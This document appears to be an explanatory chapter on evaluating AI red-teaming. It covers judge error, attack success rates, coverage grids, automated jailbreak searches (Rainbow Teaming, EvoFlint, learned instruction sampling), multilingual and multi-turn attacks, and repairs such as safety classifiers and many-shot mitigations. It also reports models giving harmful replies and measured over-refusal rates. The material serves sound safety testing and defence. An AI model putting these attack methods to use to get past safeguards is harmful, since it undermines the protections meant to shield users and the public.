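A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't distinguish a model that refuses throughout a conversation from one that almost complies. In Owiredu-Ashley's ADVERSA, published in March 2026, judges instead score every reply from 1 for a flat refusal to 5 for complete, usable help. The attacker doesn't receive these scores, so it can't learn to exploit the judges' mistakes.

The test covered 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Four attacks succeeded, three of them in the first round. In the other 11 conversations, scores varied in the early rounds and then settled at 1 or 2, so continued pressure did not gradually weaken the refusals. Pass-or-fail verdicts would have shown only that these 11 attacks failed. However, each model faced each objective only once, so the pattern may not hold in a larger test.

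### Separate scores for the request and the response

The data company Scale AI does red-teaming for AI developers and other clients. Its November 2026 guide, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), recommends two scores. The first describes what the user asked for, and graders assign it before they read the reply. Otherwise, a dangerous reply can make an innocent request look malicious, or the reverse. A cover story doesn't change the score, so graders score a request presented as fiction by what it actually asks for.

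The second score measures how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. Graders consider what the user would still have to do. Someone who receives working code only has to find a target, but someone who receives an explanation of the attack also has to write the code. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool get the same score as the complete tool.

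The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. A working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim. This suits cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need many of the same tools. A single harm score would either penalise a model for helping the defender or excuse it for helping the attacker.

Oathout and colleagues report results for only part of the method. In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 single-turn prompts to six models and had a language model mark the violations. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, while the two best closed models stayed under 1%. Judge error can't easily explain a gap that large. But a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 200 would give a model that never failed a violation rate of 0.5%, so the figures under 1% are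 weak evidence of which of the two best models is safer.

### Comparing success rates across studies

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to the results of medical trials. A higher survival rate after two years doesn't show that a treatment is better than one whose patients were followed for three. Papers on jailbreaks often make a similar mistake. One study, for example, allowed its own attack 392 replies and GCG only one.

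They argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the measurements are valid. The first condition requires the same definition of success, the same population of harmful requests and comparable limits on the attacker. The second requires suitable requests and a judge whose errors don't favour one side.

To show how much the number of attempts matters, one study sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as harmful. An earlier study had used the same requests to test 17 jailbreak methods, and the best of them reached 88% on this model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, developers of an elaborate attack need to show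 that it beats simple repetition before they can claim that its added complexity helps.

Many of those 160 requests weren't harmful either. Some were for dating app tips or explanations of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activity, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a high rate on such requests is little evidence that the models are dangerous.

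A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every target. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

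The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of which models are more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Some differences in reported success rates are too large for judge error to explain. Suppose a judge catches at least 80% of successful attacks and wrongly flags at most 10% of failed ones on every target. A reported rate of 60% then means a true rate of at least 56%, and a reported rate of 5% means a true rate of at most 6%. The gap between the targets is real if the requests and the number of attempts were the same. This argument doesn't apply to a test that only looks for successful attacks without measuring how often they occur.

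Readers can make this kind of check only if the report gives them enough information. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. Besides the exact target and the attempts allowed, a report should include:

- **The criterion.** It should explain in words what counts as a success, including the cut-off on any scale and the rule for false or partial answers.
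- **The requests.** Readers need to know where they came from and why answering them would be harmful.
- **The judge.** The report should identify the model and version, its instructions, how much of the conversation it saw and whether it also guided the attacker.
- **The judge's errors.** Testers should measure missed successes and false alarms against human labels, separately for each target and each attack method.
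- **The individual results.** With the verdict on every attempt, and controlled access to the replies themselves, other researchers can apply a different judge or cut-off without repeating the attacks.

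## Measuring how much has been covered

A success rate from an accurate judge shows how often the attacks worked, but not whether attacks the tester never tried would work. A tester can get 90% by repeating one trick, or 0% by using only attacks that every current model refuses. Readers therefore also need to know the test's coverage, which is how much of a stated range of harms, attack methods, languages and system settings the tester tried.

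### A grid for the bookshop

Suppose the bookshop wants to protect three kinds of text, and its testers have four ways of asking for it. They send single messages in English to the assistant on the website and record successes and attempts. The numbers are invented:

| | Direct question | Role-play | Persuasion | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of novels | 4/40 | 176/220 | 10/40 | Not tried |
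| System prompt | 2/40 | 8/40 | Not tried | Not tried |
| Other customers' orders | 0/20 | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |

Of the 400 attempts, 200 succeeded, so the ASR per attempt is 50%. But 176 of the successes came from one cell, where the attacker model found a role-play that worked and kept using it. In the other cells, 24 of 180 attempts succeeded, or 13%. Averaged with equal weight for each of the six tested cells, the ASR is 23%. More than half of the attempts went to that one cell, and only 20 were direct questions about customers' orders, where a leak would do the most harm.

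The testers tried six of the 12 cells, so they could claim 50% coverage, but that figure depends on which variables the grid includes. If the shop also serves customers in three languages, expects both single questions and five-message conversations, and runs the assistant on a website and in an app with a different system prompt, the full grid has 12 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 cells, and the same six are about 4% of it. Readers can't calculate either figure from a report that mentions "thousands of attacks" without describing the grid.

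Fifty attempts in each of 144 cells add up to 7,200. A shop that can't run that many can test just twelve cells, chosen so that every pair of options occurs together at least once, such as role-play with Spanish, or the app with a five-message conversation. This plan can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular options are combined, so the shop should still test customers' orders more fully. It should also leave untested cells blank, since a zero would look like evidence of safety.

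### How a search settles on one trick

An attacker model rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second method once the first one works. The attacker model in the 2022 DeepMind study, which produced many "invisible" questions, is an example. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same risk in searches that breed new prompts from old ones, where selecting prompts by a single harmfulness score can keep favoring one family of attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites evidence of lost variety in other kinds of model training and argues that testers should therefore track how varied attacks are as well as how often they succeed.

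The first well-known system to put a coverage grid at the centre of the search was Rainbow Teaming, from 2024. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, crossed ten categories of risk with ten styles of attack and set out to find one effective prompt for each of the 100 cells. Each round of the search works like this:

1. The program picks an existing prompt at random and chooses a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
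2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once for the new cell's risk category and once for its attack style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the old one.
4. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew.
5. The prompt with the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. This is the share of cells with a working prompt, so repeated successes in one cell count only once. Moving prompts between cells also helps the search, because a prompt that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another. When the team used the method to find trivia questions that a model answered wrongly, it filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch.

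Removing the similarity check in step 3 raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised a standard measure of similarity between prompts from 0.42 to 0.79. Because the categories overlap, one strong prompt with small changes could fill many cells. Someone comparing only the success rates would have preferred the test that covered less. A full grid is therefore good evidence of coverage only if its prompts differ, which testers can check by reading a sample from distant cells.

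Desell (2026) reports in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* that keeping separate "species" of prompts, to make the attacks more varied, improved coverage without lowering the toxicity of the worst replies.

### EvoFlint's search over conversations

Rainbow Teaming stores only single prompts and can cover only the attack styles its designers listed. Later work tried to remove both limits. EvoFlint (Qiao et al., 2026) keeps the risk categories but replaces the list of styles with a measure of how different two attacks are. It also stores plans for whole conversations. A plan is a series of phases, each with a goal and a maximum number of turns, and the attacker model generates the wording during the conversation.

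The search starts from plans that a language model wrote to imitate published attacks. It then repeats these steps for five generations:

1. **Create new plans.** A language model repairs an existing plan after reading where it failed (35% of new plans), varies a plan freely (35%), combines phases from two plans (20%) or invents a plan from scratch (10%).
2. **Try them.** The attacker model uses each plan in three conversations with the target, and a judge scores every reply.
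3. **Rate them.** Each plan gets two ratings, the share of its conversations that ended in a violation and the severity of the worst reply. A plan that works often with mild results and a plan that works once with a severe result can both survive.
4. **Decide which to keep.** The program converts each plan's description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together. It calculates the new plan's average distance from its nearest neighbours in the same risk category, and ranks its ratings among theirs. The new plan enters the collection unless some existing plan beats it on both distance and rank. Each category holds up to 15 plans, and the plan with the lowest combined rank drops out when the category is over-full.
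5. **Share lessons.** Another model reads the generation's conversations and writes one to three observations about the target. Later plans use the observations that seem to have helped.

Step 4 stops the collection from filling with copies, because the tenth version of a successful plan differs little from its closest neighbours and does no better than they do. An unusual plan can stay even if its success rate is modest. After five generations against GPT-4o, the collection held 39 plans, with four to ten in each of the six risk categories.

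Qiao and colleagues compared EvoFlint with six older systems on 159 HarmBench behaviours. X-Teaming was the strongest of the six on every target except GPT-4o, where a single-prompt attack called Flip reached 62.9%. EvoFlint and X-Teaming compare as follows:

| Target | EvoFlint | X-Teaming | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 76.1% | 18.2 |
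| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% | 42.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% | 15.6 |

In the paper's results, the lead averages roughly 28 points across the four targets and is smaller than that on two of them, although the text describes it as more than 28 points on every target.

The comparison has other weaknesses. All the researchers work for Reinforce Labs, which built EvoFlint. GPT-4o was the only judge, and its scores were used both to guide EvoFlint's search and to determine the final results, including those for GPT-4o as a target. EvoFlint's settings also allow its search up to 1,350 conversations with each target before it attacks the test behaviours, whereas X-Teaming starts its planning over for each behaviour.

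X-Teaming's runs were also incomplete. On GPT-5.4 it finished 155 of the 159 behaviours, and the missing four could hardly change the result. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 it finished only 94, with 19 successes (20.2%). Its rate over all 159 would have been 12% if the other 65 attacks had all failed, and 53% if they had all succeeded, which is well above EvoFlint's 35.8%. The higher figure is unlikely, but EvoFlint's lead on this target is much less certain than it appears from the table.

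### What an average hides

EvoFlint's results by category are more useful to a safety team than its lead over other systems:

| Risk category | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 0% | 47% |
| Illegal activity | 9% | 36% |
| Cybercrime | 91% | 88% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks safer than GPT-5.4 on average, but it did slightly worse on cybercrime, where both models failed on most behaviours. A company building a coding assistant would care far more about the last row than about the 35.8% average. GPT-5.4 was also weak on misinformation, where EvoFlint succeeded on 85% of the behaviours.

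These percentages are based on only about 26 behaviours per category, on average, because HarmBench has 159 in total. One behaviour therefore changes a typical category's rate by almost four percentage points. Some categories may also contain milder requests than others, which could partly explain a high rate on cybercrime. A tester who finds a gap between categories should read the successful conversations before concluding that the model had too little safety training on the subject.

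### Sampling from trillions of combinations

Testers can also build attacks from parts that other people have already used. WildTeaming, an earlier system, draws at random from about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics from the internet and combines them into instructions for an attacker model. Combining one request with two tactics gives 50,000 × 13,000², or more than 8 trillion, possible instructions, and a random search does not favor the more promising ones.

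In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced the random choice with a small neural network that learns from the judge's verdicts during the test. For every attempt, the program draws 500 random combinations. The network predicts how likely each one is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is, then draws a score from the range of plausible values. The program uses the combination with the highest score. An untested combination has a wide range, so it sometimes scores high enough to be tried. The program never reuses a combination that has succeeded.

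One setting controls how much the network explores. With 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B and one tactic per instruction, the team at Capital One got these results:

| | Random choice | Learned, more exploration | Learned, less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among the successes | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity of those requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

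The version with less exploration had five times as many successes as random choice but covered only 22% more requests. The version with more exploration had about a third as many successes as the first version but covered the most requests of the three. A team could use less exploration to find the worst weakness quickly, or more exploration to map the weaknesses. Ranking the systems by success rate alone would always favour less exploration.

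The test tried only a tiny part of the space of 8 trillion combinations. Even with one tactic per instruction, as in the table, there are about 672 million combinations, and 10,000 attempts are about one in 67,000 of them. The network can still learn something about the rest, because it predicts similar results for similar texts. What it learned also carried over between models. After training on the much weaker Mistral 7B, the version with less exploration succeeded in 25% of attempts on Llama 3 70B, compared with 9% for random choice.

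On HarmBench, with up to 150 attempts per behaviour, the sampler elicited 93.4% of the behaviours from Llama 3 70B, compared with a published figure of 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Zymet and colleagues tested only three open-weight models, none newer than Llama 3.3, so these results are weak evidence about current commercial systems. Because every tactic comes from an existing collection, the sampler is better suited to checking known tactics thoroughly than to discovering new ones.

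### An outside study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) reports the broadest published test of current commercial models, as measured by the number of harmful requests. He attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. Franco works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which has no affiliation with Anthropic, and used an attack toolkit from his own laboratory there.

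The June 2026 version of the study used four families of attack. Whenever the toolkit's own scorer recorded a success, three judges from different companies reviewed the reply, and at least two had to find it harmful:

| Attack family | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Branching search guided by the target's replies | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| PAIR | Rewrites its prompt after each refusal | 8.0% | 4.3% |
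| PAP | Rewords the request persuasively, without using the replies | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| h4rm3l | Applies fixed changes such as encodings and templates | 0.2% | 0.04% |

The judges confirmed 1,620 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. The two adaptive attacks, TAP and PAIR, produced 77% of the successes on Opus 4.8 and 91% on Fable 5, mostly within the first two rounds of rewriting.

Part of this advantage comes from additional tries, since TAP and PAIR can send many prompts for one request, while each h4rm3l attempt sends one. But six h4rm3l attempts on every request succeeded on at most 85 of the 7,826 requests on Opus 4.8, or 1.1%, so the difference is too large for extra tries alone to explain. Static attacks also differ in strength. PAP, like h4rm3l, doesn't react to the target, but it succeeded 20 times as often per attempt on Opus 4.8. A static test made up only of encodings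 and templates would therefore have missed requests that a persuasive rewording could get through.

A pooled ASR depends heavily on its denominator, and adding attacks that don't work lowers it. The 46,956 h4rm3l attempts on each model make up about 70% of all attempts in the study. Pooled over the four families, the ASR on Opus 4.8 is only 2.4%, because so many of those attempts had little chance of succeeding. Franco's chart of robustness by category uses pooled rates and puts Opus 4.8 at about 96% on child safety, but TAP alone succeeded on 27.6% of the child-safety requests.

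The grid is also incomplete because a software fault stopped the PAIR attacks on Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories. Five categories therefore have no PAIR results, including child safety, where TAP did best against that model. Franco calls the 4.3% a lower bound. The number of successes is a lower bound, but the rate is not, because the remaining attacks could have raised or lowered it.

The study covers a broad range of harms, but all four families attack with single prompts, so it has no results for multi-turn conversations. It also leaves out production safeguards such as system prompts and output filters, which Franco expects would make the attacks succeed less often in real use.

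A later revision adds Claude Fable 5.1 and requires at least four of five judges to agree. It counts 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, although the Fable 5.1 count comes from half as many attack families. Franco concludes that Fable 5.1 lost most of Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8. The models' weak points also differed, so a team that upgraded to Fable 5.1 could not have relied on a grid filled in for Fable 5.

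### Languages and longer conversations

English-only tests leave out the language dimension of the grid for any service whose users write in other languages. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues at Amazon (2025) tested six models in seven languages, with five turns per conversation. The attacker model wrote in English, and a translation program converted its messages into the test language and the replies back into English. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the English version.

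Averaged over the six models, attacks succeeded in 41% of English conversations, 53% of German ones and 71% of Japanese ones. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate in English, at 27%, but its rate in Japanese was 65%. Meta doesn't officially support Japanese in the Llama models, but users can still prompt them in Japanese and get answers in it.

The study's best-known result is that models had up to 195% more failures than in a single English turn. That is a relative increase, from 21% to 62%, and it combines two changes. These averages leave out the two smallest models:

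| | After one turn | After five turns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

Adding turns in English raised the rate by 15 percentage points, and switching to Japanese raised it by 13. Adding the two effects together gives an expected rate of 49% for five turns in Japanese, but the measured rate was 62%. Only a test of the combination could reveal this difference, so a plan should cover pairs of options as well as each option alone.

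The models date from 2024, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to newer ones. The percentages also depend on the judge. With Llama Guard 3 as judge, the rates were four to five times lower, although languages with non-Latin alphabets still did worse. When Singhania and colleagues read a sample of the replies, they found Llama Guard had missed many violations.

Machine translation makes such tests affordable. In a comparison using single prompts, human and machine translations gave success rates within five percentage points of each other. However, attacks composed in English and then translated won't include slang, mixed languages or local references. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 with harmful requests covered seven languages but used single turns, so they don't fill the lower right-hand cell of the table above.

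### What people find that automation misses

The strongest early evidence for human testing is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), which compared expert human testers with six automated attacks on four defences. The human testers, who could hold a conversation through a chat interface, succeeded markedly more often. The researchers collected 537 successful conversations, averaging between five and six prompts each. *M2S* reports a similar gap, with people succeeding more than 70% of the time and automated single prompts less than 10%.

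Automated attackers can now hold conversations, so they may have closed much of this gap. The result still shows that a low success rate can be very misleading when the test leaves out a whole method of attack. The defences had done well against single prompts, which made up most automated testing at the time.

People don't cover the grid evenly either. In a human red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 conversations, or 51% of the total. Data poisoning had the highest success rate of any family of human techniques, at only 17.2%. Participants could also test ready-made prompts optimised by automated searches, and these did better than any human technique. Participants had limited time, which favours ready-made attacks and familiar ideas.

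*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why success rates for people and programs are hard to compare. Open competitions attract both beginners and experts, so an average over all submissions understates what a skilled attacker can do. An automated attack may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, which lowers its success rate per attempt even if it finds more failures per hour. Comparing the number of behaviours broken for the same money or time would be fairer, though the result would still depend on who took part.

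Newer comparisons have mixed results. In the 2025 test of GPT-OSS-20B, with equal query budgets, an automated system found more failures than human experts. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, an outside team completed one cyber task, while Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none. One success is too few to establish that people are better, but it is a failure that the automated test had not found.

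Testers can combine the results of human and automated attacks instead of comparing them. In *Render Before Reading* (September 2026), a study of prompt injection, seven experts spent 144 hours attacking the system, at a cost of about $20,000. The researchers pooled these attacks with those of two automated methods, replayed them all against six models, and counted a case as broken if any attack worked. The pooled rate can exceed that of the best single attacker, because different attacks may break different cases. If people broke cases 1 to 4 out of ten (40%) and a program broke cases 3 to 8 (60%), the pooled rate would be 80%.

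Human ideas can also widen an automated search. EvoFlint accepts expert-written plans as starting points, although Qiao and colleagues used only machine-written ones. In the Amazon study, the 117 human-written conversation openings were more varied in meaning than the 1,190 model-written ones. But openings from the larger of the two attacker models succeeded slightly more often than the human-written ones, so a tester who kept only the most successful openings would have lost some of that variety.

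### What zero successes prove

Some cells of a grid will contain attempts but no successes. The retry formula also shows what such a result proves. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail, to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Tries without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
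|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If all 300 attempts fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. A rate just under 1% would still not stop a persistent attacker. If the judge misses one success in five, the bound rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%.

The tries have to be independent. If a target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sending ten prompts 30 times each counts as only ten tries, and the bound is 26%. The tries also have to come from the cell being measured. If a tester spreads 300 failed tries equally over 12 cells, the average rate over those cells is below about 1%, but each cell has had only 25 tries, so the rate in any one of them could be as high as 11%.

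Above all, the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, so a valid bound for one attack method doesn't limit the success rate of another. In Franco's June results, PAP's persuasive rewordings failed on all of the roughly 300 requests about copyright and other intellectual property put to Fable 5. If those requests are a fair sample of their kind, PAP's success rate is below about 1%. TAP succeeded on eight of the same requests, or 2.6%. For misinformation and political harm, PAP failed on all of about 530 requests, which gives a bound of 0.6%, while TAP succeeded on 39, or 7.3%.

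EvoFlint's 0% for chemical and biological behaviours on Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the same limit and comes from a smaller sample. If that category had the average of about 26 behaviours, EvoFlint could still break up to 11% of similar ones. For the bookshop, all 20 direct questions about other customers' orders failed, but such questions could still succeed up to 14% of the time. The three blank cells beside that result have no bound.

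## Using the results to make and check fixes

Most of the bookshop's 200 successful attacks came from one kind of role-play, so a team that addressed them one at a time would repeat much of its work. Before changing anything, the team has to work out how many different failures it has found, which ones matter, and which part of the system allowed each one.

### From transcript to repair

Take the question about which suspects could return in a sequel, which led the assistant to leave out the gardener. The bookshop's team could handle it like this:

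1. **Reproduce it.** The team sends the same messages in new conversations to the same version of the system. One failed rerun proves little. If an attack works again only 15% of the time, as best-of-N prompts did on one model, it takes 19 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.
2. **Group it with similar findings.** Findings belong together if one repair would stop them all. A question about who attends the dinner in the last chapter shares few words with the sequel question, but both reveal the culprit by omission.
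3. **Rate its severity and ease.** A spoiled ending does little harm, though any visitor could cause it. Another customer's address would be serious even if it took a thousand attempts.
4. **Find the layer that failed.** The logs show that the search tool put the ending into the context, the model didn't treat an omission as a disclosure, and the filter looked only for a name beside a word like "killer".
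5. **Choose the repair.** The shop can't retrain a rented model, but it can rewrite the system prompt, extend the filter or delete the endings from its plot notes.
6. **Retest.** The team runs the old attacks again, along with attacks that nobody used in designing the repair.

Skipping the fourth step can lead a team to repair the wrong thing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic. An outside tester seemed to have defeated a classifier that cuts off harmful replies while the model is writing them. The classifier had flagged the text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the tester, so retraining the classifier would not have helped.

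### Training the model on multi-turn attacks

A developer can use successful attacks for more safety training. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for multi-turn attacks by training an attacker model and a target against each other. In each of three rounds, the attacker pursued 600 harmful goals in conversations of up to five turns. The target also received 1,000 harmless prompts to keep it useful. Both models then trained on the results.

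The reply that lets an attack succeed may come several turns before any harmful text appears. Training only on the last reply would miss it. Guo and colleagues therefore take two possible replies to the same message, *r* and *r*′, and continue both conversations to the end. A reward model scores the endings for safety and helpfulness, which gives *R* and *R*′. Training then adjusts the target so that

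(1/η) · [log(π₁(*r*)/π₀(*r*)) − log(π₁(*r*′)/π₀(*r*′))] ≈ *R* − *R*′

Here π₀ is the target's probability of giving a reply before the adjustment, π₁ is the probability after it, and η sets how much a difference in score changes the probabilities. If the conversation containing *r* ends better than the one containing *r*′, *r* becomes more likely relative to *r*′, even if both replies looked harmless at the time.

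On Zephyr 7B, a small open model, the success rate of the trained attacker fell from 74.5% to 23.5%. The rate also fell for two attack methods not used in the training, from 43.5% to 12.5% for ActorAttack and from 57.5% to 19.5% for RedQueen. All three rates fell by about two-thirds or slightly more, so the target had learned to resist more than the attacker it was trained against. But ActorAttack still succeeded on one behaviour in eight, and RedQueen on about one in five. Guo and colleagues also trained only targets with 7 billion parameters.

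The costs are less clear. Scores for general ability hardly changed. In the main results, wrongful refusals fell from 28.3% to 23.1%, yet the text reports a 5.62% increase in refusals of safe requests. The method also processed about 20% more tokens than training on the last turn alone. (The paper gives 16.96%, which is the increase as a share of the new total.)

### Classifiers around the model

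Classifiers that check messages and replies can stop attacks without changing the model. Sharma and colleagues train theirs from a "constitution", a written list of rules for what the model may and may not discuss. A helpful-only model uses these rules to write example requests and replies. It also writes new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreaks, including long prompts and multi-turn conversations, so automated red-teaming supplies training data as well as test results. When a new kind of harm appears, the developer edits the rules and generates new examples.

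One classifier reads the user's message, and another scores the reply after every token and can stop it partway through. On an automated test with jailbreaks held out from training, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of attempts to get information on chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the service by 23.7%.

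Those figures describe an improved version. Human testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject area. The prototype refused many more legitimate requests, so the testers' failure is only indirect evidence about the improved version.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a long, innocent-looking text, or get the model to reply in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap suggests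 that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

The team's fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. It needed more computation, so they added a first classifier that uses less and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to internal activations that the model already computes.

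| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Attempts by testers | High-risk failures found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

A high-risk failure is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The new design saves a lot of computation, but its gain in security is less certain because these failures are so rare. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four failures instead of one, and chance alone would produce a result that good more than one time in ten. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new design's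 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 study. But the older design in their comparison refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for little of that drop.

In this documented case, test findings led a developer to redesign its safeguards, but the case doesn't show that automated testing produced those findings. Cunningham and colleagues don't say that software discovered the two weaknesses, and the failure counts come from human testers. They measured the refusal rate in December 2025 through a "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, which normally means that the classifiers score real messages without affecting the replies.

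### Retraining quickly from a few examples

Attackers have publicly broken some of the strongest published defences within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that developers watch for new attacks and block each kind soon after it appears. A language model takes one successful example of an attack and writes about 1,000 variants aimed at other behaviours. The developer then uses these variants and ordinary requests to train a classifier that checks incoming messages.

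The tests covered six kinds of attack, including PAIR, Crescendo and a many-shot attack, on three target models. Given one example of each kind, the retrained classifier reduced the success of new attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6%. Success fell by 93.6% on altered versions that were not used in the retraining, such as a many-shot attack with more examples. If an attack had worked half the time before the retraining, these reductions would leave success rates of 0.2% and 3.2%.

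The choice of filter strongly affected the results. Automatically written text patterns also cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold after a single example, but their effectiveness dropped much more on the altered versions. A team under pressure might well choose patterns because they are quick to write and easy to inspect. They are suitable as a stopgap, as long as the team understands that a good score on the known attacks doesn't make them a lasting fix.

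The retrained classifier only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. However, Peng and colleagues took the harmless requests for both training and testing from the same public collection of chats, and they acknowledge that this may have helped keep the increase small. Their method also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, since an unnoticed attack provides no example to train on.

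### Repairs for many-shot attacks

Anil and colleagues tried to train models to resist many-shot attacks. Ordinary safety training raised the power law's starting level, *C*, but did not lower its slope, α, and training on attacks with up to ten examples had much the same effect. In their summary for Anthropic's website, they write that this training "merely delayed the jailbreak". If α is 0.5, doubling *C* forces the attacker to use four times as many examples, which could protect a model with a short context window but not one that accepts hundreds of thousands of tokens.

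Changing the prompt before it reached the model was more successful in one case. With 205 examples and a final request about deception, the attack succeeded 61% of the time when the prompt was left unchanged. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt reduced that rate only to 54%, but placing written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. The team didn't measure how often the warnings made the model refuse legitimate long prompts, and left that to future work.

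Anthropic had added mitigations to its live systems and briefed other developers by the time it published the attack in April 2024. A language model wrote the attack's examples, so this case links machine-written attacks to a change in a live service more clearly than the later classifier work does. Anthropic didn't say which mitigations it had deployed.

A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, which shares an author with the 2024 study, reported that training could reduce the slope as well. It combined two fixes for Llama 3.1 8B. First, the service strips out the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. Second, the developer trains the model on about 4,000 examples, which include ordinary conversations, harmless pattern-learning tasks and many-shot attacks that end in a proper reply. The trained model produced almost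 no harmful replies, even with the longest attacks that fitted into the context window, usually 48 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful.

The two studies may not conflict. The 2024 team trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30, so it measured whether the repair carried over to longer attacks. The 2025 team trained on attacks at least as long as those in its tests. For one set of questions, the slope was flatter but not zero. The team estimates that jailbreaks on those questions would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context window of the model it tested but would easily fit in models with longer windows.

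### Repairs for leaked text

How a developer fixes a leak depends on where the leaked text came from. If it was memorised from training data, the developer can remove duplicate passages before training the next model, since models reproduce repeated passages more readily. The next model can still memorise a passage that appears only once. For a model already in use, the developer can block replies that match protected text. The filter has to catch near copies too, because the models in the book-extraction study changed some words. The text also remains in the weights, so an attack that disguises the output may still extract it.

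If a system prompt contains keys or passwords, the fix is to move them somewhere the model can't access. The team can confirm the fix by checking that these secrets no longer appear in anything sent to the model, which is more conclusive than any number of failed attacks.

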